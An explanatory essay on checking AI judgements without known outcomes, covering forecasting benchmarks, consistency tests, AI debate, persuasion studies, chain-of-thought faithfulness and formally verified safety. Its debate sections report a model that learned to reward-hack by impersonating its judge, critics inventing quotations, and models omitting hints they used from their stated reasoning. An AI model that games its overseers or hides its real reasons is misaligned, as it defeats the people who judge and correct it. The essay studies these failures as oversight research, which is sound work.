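Testing a model on past events is risky, because the answers may be in its training data or turn up in a web search. The overview *AI forecasting in 2026* says that many papers claiming that AI has beaten the best human forecasters report leaks of this kind, and it does not treat these papers as conclusive. Two of the main comparisons, ForecastBench and the tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoid the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

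ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and it generates the rest from databases of, for example, share prices or economic statistics, as Epoch AI describes. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In early results for database questions alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

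Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, with zero meaning that the teams did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
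| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led another Metaculus contest, the Summer Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

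Such fast progress surprised some people. An earlier report on ForecastBench, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger), contrasts two predictions of when AI would match top forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the ForecastBench comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but several of its points are sound. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update them, whereas they normally work in teams. The AI systems have kept improving since then. They have also answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable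 over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are just copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the price of each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well a forecaster would do by handing that price straight back. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. These are the scores for market questions in August 2026:

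| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they saw, so they would have done better to repeat it. Only the superforecasters and Cassi's system beat the price by more than chance would easily explain. One or two of 527 forecasters might do that by luck, but luck is less likely here because other people had already singled out these two. Cassi's system therefore probably adds information to the market price, as the superforecasters do, though most AI entries don't.

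The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on standard questions about the near future. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to find out how well these systems do on other kinds of question. One kind is conditional, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, no outcome will show whether the forecast was good.

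### Consistency without outcomes

For some judgements, the outcome is never known or is known too late to be useful. A court may never learn whether a defendant was guilty, and nobody choosing a policy now can wait until 2060 to see what it achieved. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, suggest looking instead for sets of answers that can't all be right. They found a chess program that gave opposite evaluations of two equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

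The rules of chess guarantee that the two positions are equivalent, and by definition a sports record can't get worse. But the principle that a further crime should never help someone get bail is a claim about law and crime. Logic alone doesn't guarantee it, so a tester who relies on it needs to defend it.

Probabilities allow stricter checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and others, tests whether models give consistent probabilities to logically related events. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. Even OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, often broke such rules by more than someone who gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6.

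Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the Dutch book argument into a test by looking for bets that make a guaranteed profit at a model's odds. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that no such bets exist if the odds are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked models how a share price would move the next day, measuring the movement in units of its recent standard deviation. One model gave these answers:

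| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The return is between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| The return is between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| The return is between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. Suppose the model has to trade tickets at these prices, each paying $1 if its event happens. A trader buys a ticket from the model for each of the two narrower ranges, paying 78.33 cents in total, and sells it a ticket for the whole range for 81.67 cents. If the return is between −1 and 1, the trader collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. If it isn't, no ticket pays anything. The trader keeps 3.34 cents either way.

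The trader has bet on three tickets, so the profit is about 1.11 cents per ticket, which matches the smallest correction that makes the forecasts add up. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount is enough, and no set of smaller changes would be. A tester can therefore be sure that at least one of the original forecasts was wrong by at least 0.0111, without knowing the true probabilities or waiting for the next day's price. The corrected forecasts also get a slightly better Brier score whatever the share price does.

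Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 questions about each of 100 cases, with each question in a separate session, and had a program find the most profitable set of bets. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked across the models. Questions about two shares or several days at once made the forecasts less coherent. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. Telling a model to start by counting past returns, which is sensible advice, also made its forecasts less coherent.

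The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But accuracy varied little, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, while coherence varied a hundredfold. In their 2024 study, Paleka and others also found that some consistency checks correlated strongly with Brier scores. Consistency could therefore help testers choose between models before outcomes are known.

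That may stop working if developers train models to be consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training a model to predict outcomes also made its forecasts more coherent, though it wasn't trained for coherence. Training a model for coherence need not improve its predictions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training models against an opponent that searches for guaranteed profits. This would remove contradictions, but a model can remove them without learning anything about the world.

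Andrews and Sarkar illustrate this with a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent. The forecaster's odds are coherent, so nobody can combine bets at those odds into a guaranteed profit, but anyone with ordinary knowledge of shares would gladly bet against them. In the town Jaynes imagined, where masked men with bags of jewellery always turn out to be innocent, a policeman could give every one of them a 99 per cent chance of being a thief and a 1 per cent chance of being innocent, and those two numbers would pass any consistency check.

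## Checking the argument behind a judgement

A tester can score a forecaster's answers against outcomes, or check them for contradictions, without knowing the reasons behind them. A magistrate who must decide tonight whether to hold the man in the mask has no outcome to score, but can ask for the policeman's reasons. However, a verifier (a person or program that checks an answer) usually knows less than whoever produced it, and may need help telling good reasons from bad ones. An opponent could help by attacking the reasons, or a formal proof could help by deriving the conclusion from stated assumptions.

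### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side wins only if the other loses, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to settle a small point about passports, instead of comparing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali.

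Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose the limit is 16. The correct answer is 6, but Alice claims 7. At each stage she has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where her number is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she divides it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 primes | 4 up to 8, then 3 | 9 to 16 |
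| 9 to 16 | 3 primes | 1 up to 12, then 2 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 primes | 1 up to 14, then 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. Each stage halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion takes about 30 stages. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob could not have won, because every half he disputed would have led to a true claim.

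### What the complexity result assumes

To find out which problems debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. If a single system presents an answer with supporting evidence and nobody replies, such a judge can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Each further turn of debate lets the judge handle problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. When the number of turns can grow as a power of the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and most computer scientists believe that it is much larger than NP.

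The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about the final step and that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. Bob beat Alice because he could count the primes and so knew which half contained the false claim. Counting the primes up to 16 is easy, but counting them up to a hundred-digit number may be impossible in practice.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who can take exponentially many. However, under these rules the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own version is short.

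Irving and colleagues knew that their theorem was only an analogy for debates between AI systems with human judges. They based the practical case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they said experiments would have to test. In their own experiment, two programs argued about which digit appeared in a picture, and a third program judged the debate from only the pixels they revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. A judge who cannot check the debaters' facts does not have this protection.

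### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate.

They illustrate the problem with a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. Both debaters know at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot say which without information about the factors, and dividing the ranges further doesn't help.

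Suppose an argument's conclusion depends on all 100 of its steps, and exactly one step is wrong. Neither debater has any idea where the error is. If the judge can check only one step, the honest debater has to pick it at random, so the dishonest debater wins 99 debates out of 100.

Checking more steps raises the judge's confidence only slowly. Suppose he first thinks it equally likely that all 100 steps are right and that exactly one is wrong, and every step he checks is right.

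| Steps checked | Chance of finding the error if there is one | Probability that the argument is sound if every check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.503 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.526 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.667 |
| 90 | 90% | 0.909 |
| 100 | 100% | 1 |

The judge can't simply reject arguments of this kind, because many honest arguments are also long and depend on every step. The dishonest debater can say that an honest argument like this must contain a mistake without being able to find one. Even small doubts about each step add up. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge would have needed at least 99 per cent confidence in individual steps of some of the honest physics arguments, which they considered unreasonable to expect.

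Their recipe lets a debater build such an argument without knowing where the error is. He chooses a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He asserts it, then repeats the process with another. If his answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024. He has almost certainly asserted something false that supports his answer, but neither he nor his opponent knows which subclaim it is.

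Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support a long argument only if the debaters could find a single flaw in it or the argument would survive a few flaws. Suppose an argument with 100 steps fails only when at least 20 are wrong. Checking ten steps at random would then expose a failed argument at least 90 per cent of the time.

They also think that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's confidence may come from concepts and instincts acquired through long experience, such as the policeman's nights on the street. An AI system that learned from billions of words could have the same difficulty explaining its judgements.

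### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each subclaim. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, her score rises by the size of his error, and if she is wrong, it falls by the same amount. They then repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

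In the case with 100 steps, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each step then has a probability of 0.99 of being right, but the conclusion has a probability of 0. Suppose Alice picks a step and says that 0.99 is too low. If the step is right, she gains 0.01, and if it is wrong, she loses 0.99. She doesn't know where the error is either, so her expected gain is

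0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Bob has rejected the conclusion without locating the error, and Alice cannot profit from his uncertainty.

Now suppose that all 100 steps are right and Bob is the dishonest one. He can give exactly the same probabilities. Alice can show that any step she picks is right, but this gains her only 0.01, even though Bob's probability for the conclusion is as wrong as it could be.

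Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, whatever ε is and however the errors are related. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100, because a 0.01 chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail.

They contrast such fragile arguments with an argument about what most studies of a drug found. Suppose 40 of 60 studies found that the drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 10 of the 40 are wrong. To give the majority a probability of 0, Bob must give at least one of those 40 studies a probability of 0.75 or less, and Alice can gain at least 0.25 by choosing it. For this argument, ρ is only 4.

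If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can win against any Bob by being honest. An honest Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's can also win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. This requires a small number of subclaims in each round, because the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with that number. The debaters would therefore have to divide the 100 steps into stages. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by a method that needs the true answers in advance, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not whether training would find it. A July 2026 revision corrected a mistake in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

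These rules protect a judge against fragile false arguments by rejecting fragile true ones as well. That is acceptable when many separate pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but not in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for proofs in Lean. The rules don't help an honest expert whose only argument is a long chain of plausible steps that no proof checker can check.

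### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate helped judges in a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and others, where the judges could not see a text that the debaters had read. In another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and others, judges who could see all the relevant information gained little or nothing from debate. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text, rather than from judges assessing arguments better.

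Elasky and colleagues gave their judges full information. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer, a copy of that model acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with a version without the critic. Their score gave equal weight to how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones.

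| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both problems before relying on a critic.

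People can benefit from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 of people's decisions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which might be true or false, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

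Tossing a coin would have given 50 per cent, so the debates corrected many mistakes but left people unreliable. Groups whose members cast weighted votes after a debate did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. AI judges benefited less consistently. In one version of the test, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which could be due to chance.

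How much the AI advisers oppose each other may also affect how well a judge does. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, it did 6.3 per cent better on average for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse for two stronger groups. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreed explanation than to choose between two skilful opponents.

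A judge that works well at first may fail when developers train a model to win its approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. In another version, a critic argued against each answer and earned more reward when the judge rejected it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison, where a program rewarded correct answers directly.

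| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that knows the correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point increase is small. More importantly, when the judge worked alone, accuracy later fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60 per cent of the way through training almost every answer contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak and the impersonation did not appear.

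This success depended on limiting critics to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Even with the limit, critics facing a deliberately weakened judge often invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that training for debate will produce critics that exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also tested only mathematics, where it is comparatively easy to show that an objection is false.

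### Persuasion without accuracy

A judge who feels convinced may be responding to something other than the quality of the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems and people could change opinions in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the policies, prepared in advance and could win bonuses.

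| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

Debaters who then practised against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to the length and speed of the debaters' own, its advantage disappeared. The limit cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

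Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. These correlations don't prove that adding claims causes persuasion, but they fit the experiment in which the AI had to write less.

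The effect faded from 12.9 to 1.9 points when the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later, but a judge in a debate decides at once, before the effect can fade. These conversations show that a person's confidence after hearing a one-sided case is poor evidence that the case is sound. They don't show that debate fails, because nobody argued the other side, and Carro and colleagues' participants learned more from two opposing advocates than from one.

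### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers call the chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

Faithfulness matters for plausible inference because every stated reason can be genuine while the selection is misleading. It would not matter for a proof, which a proof checker can accept without knowing where it came from. Suppose a model reviews the policeman's evidence and reads a note from his superior saying that the man is guilty. It then lists the mask, the alarm and the window as its reasons, but leaves out that a neighbour recognised the man as the owner. A magistrate who didn't know that the note had influenced the model might mistake this list for a fair summary of the evidence.

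*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a common test that adds a misleading hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer but the stated reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and others in which reasoning models that used such a hint acknowledged it less than 20 per cent of the time.

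Other tests change the reasoning itself or the facts cited in it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), if replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step is irrelevant. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they affect what the model writes next. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes changing the facts presented as decisive in a model's explanation. For example, if a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan application is the applicant's low income, raising the income should change the decision.

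The results depend on the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. This is encouraging because a verifier most needs help with hard problems. But the paper also cites a study in which models kept producing reasoning long after their answer was fixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs in ordinary use, without a planted hint.

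A model's stated reasoning could pass one of these tests and still be incomplete or bad. The answer could depend on every step the model wrote and also on a hint it didn't mention, and changing the steps would not reveal the omission. Even a complete and faithful account could describe bad reasoning, so a verifier who knew how the model reached its verdict would still have to decide how much weight each reason deserved.

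### Proofs from a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the assumptions into a mathematical model of the world. The approach also needs a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. The aim is to show that an AI system is safe, but the same method could apply to any judgement that can be derived from explicit assumptions.

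One of their simpler examples concerns a self-driving car with two ways to detect objects, such as a camera and radar. Suppose each fails on 1 trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 trip in a million. A program can check this derivation, just as it can check a mathematical proof.

However, the derivation doesn't show whether the failures are independent. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures happen in fog that disables both. The sensors then fail together on at least 1 trip in 10,000, which is 100 times the calculated rate. The calculation contains no mistake, but deciding whether fog or anything else links the failures takes the kind of judgement that the proof was meant to replace.

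Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes its two parts, a Bayesian model of the world and an inference machine that uses the model to answer questions. Scientist AI could, for example, estimate the consequences of an action that another AI system recommends. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the idea, compares the system's predictor to a network of theories that people can question.

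*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Software would first turn most written sources into statements about who said what. An article that claims a drug works would count as evidence that its author made the claim, and the system would have to infer whether the claim was true. Training would push the predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes's theorem gives for a chosen prior and this evidence. The predictor could return intermediate statements with an answer, much like the outline of a proof. A separate check would withhold answers it predicted would cause too much harm.

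They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would be dangerous despite this check. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and they argue that few predictors do so and that nothing in training rewards it. But the theorem measures harm by the ideal Bayesian probabilities, which may differ from the truth. If the evidence contains nothing about some hazard, those probabilities can be badly wrong even though the theorem holds. Bengio and colleagues have also specified what the software that converts sources must do, but they have not yet provided a complete algorithm for it.

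Defenders of explicit models can reply that a stated assumption is easier to criticise than a bare verdict. An engineer who reads that the car is judged safe on the assumption that its sensors fail independently can ask whether fog would make them fail together. The proof also shows exactly which conclusions depend on that assumption. This is useful even though the assumption may be false, and more useful if the engineer can correct it and have a program recalculate the result.

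The reply is strongest when the assumptions are few and readable. A learned world model with billions of weights could be as hard to examine as the system it was meant to check, and a model written as millions of ordinary sentences would be readable only in small parts. A missing assumption is also harder to notice than a false one. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution, but someone still has to judge whether it leaves anything out.

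Debate could help with this part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future rules might require formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and leave less precise ones to debaters. For the self-driving car, a program would check the multiplication and the debaters would argue about whether the sensors fail independently. A critic could undermine that assumption with a single example, such as fog that makes both sensors fail at once, and a judge could understand the example without knowing how to build either sensor.
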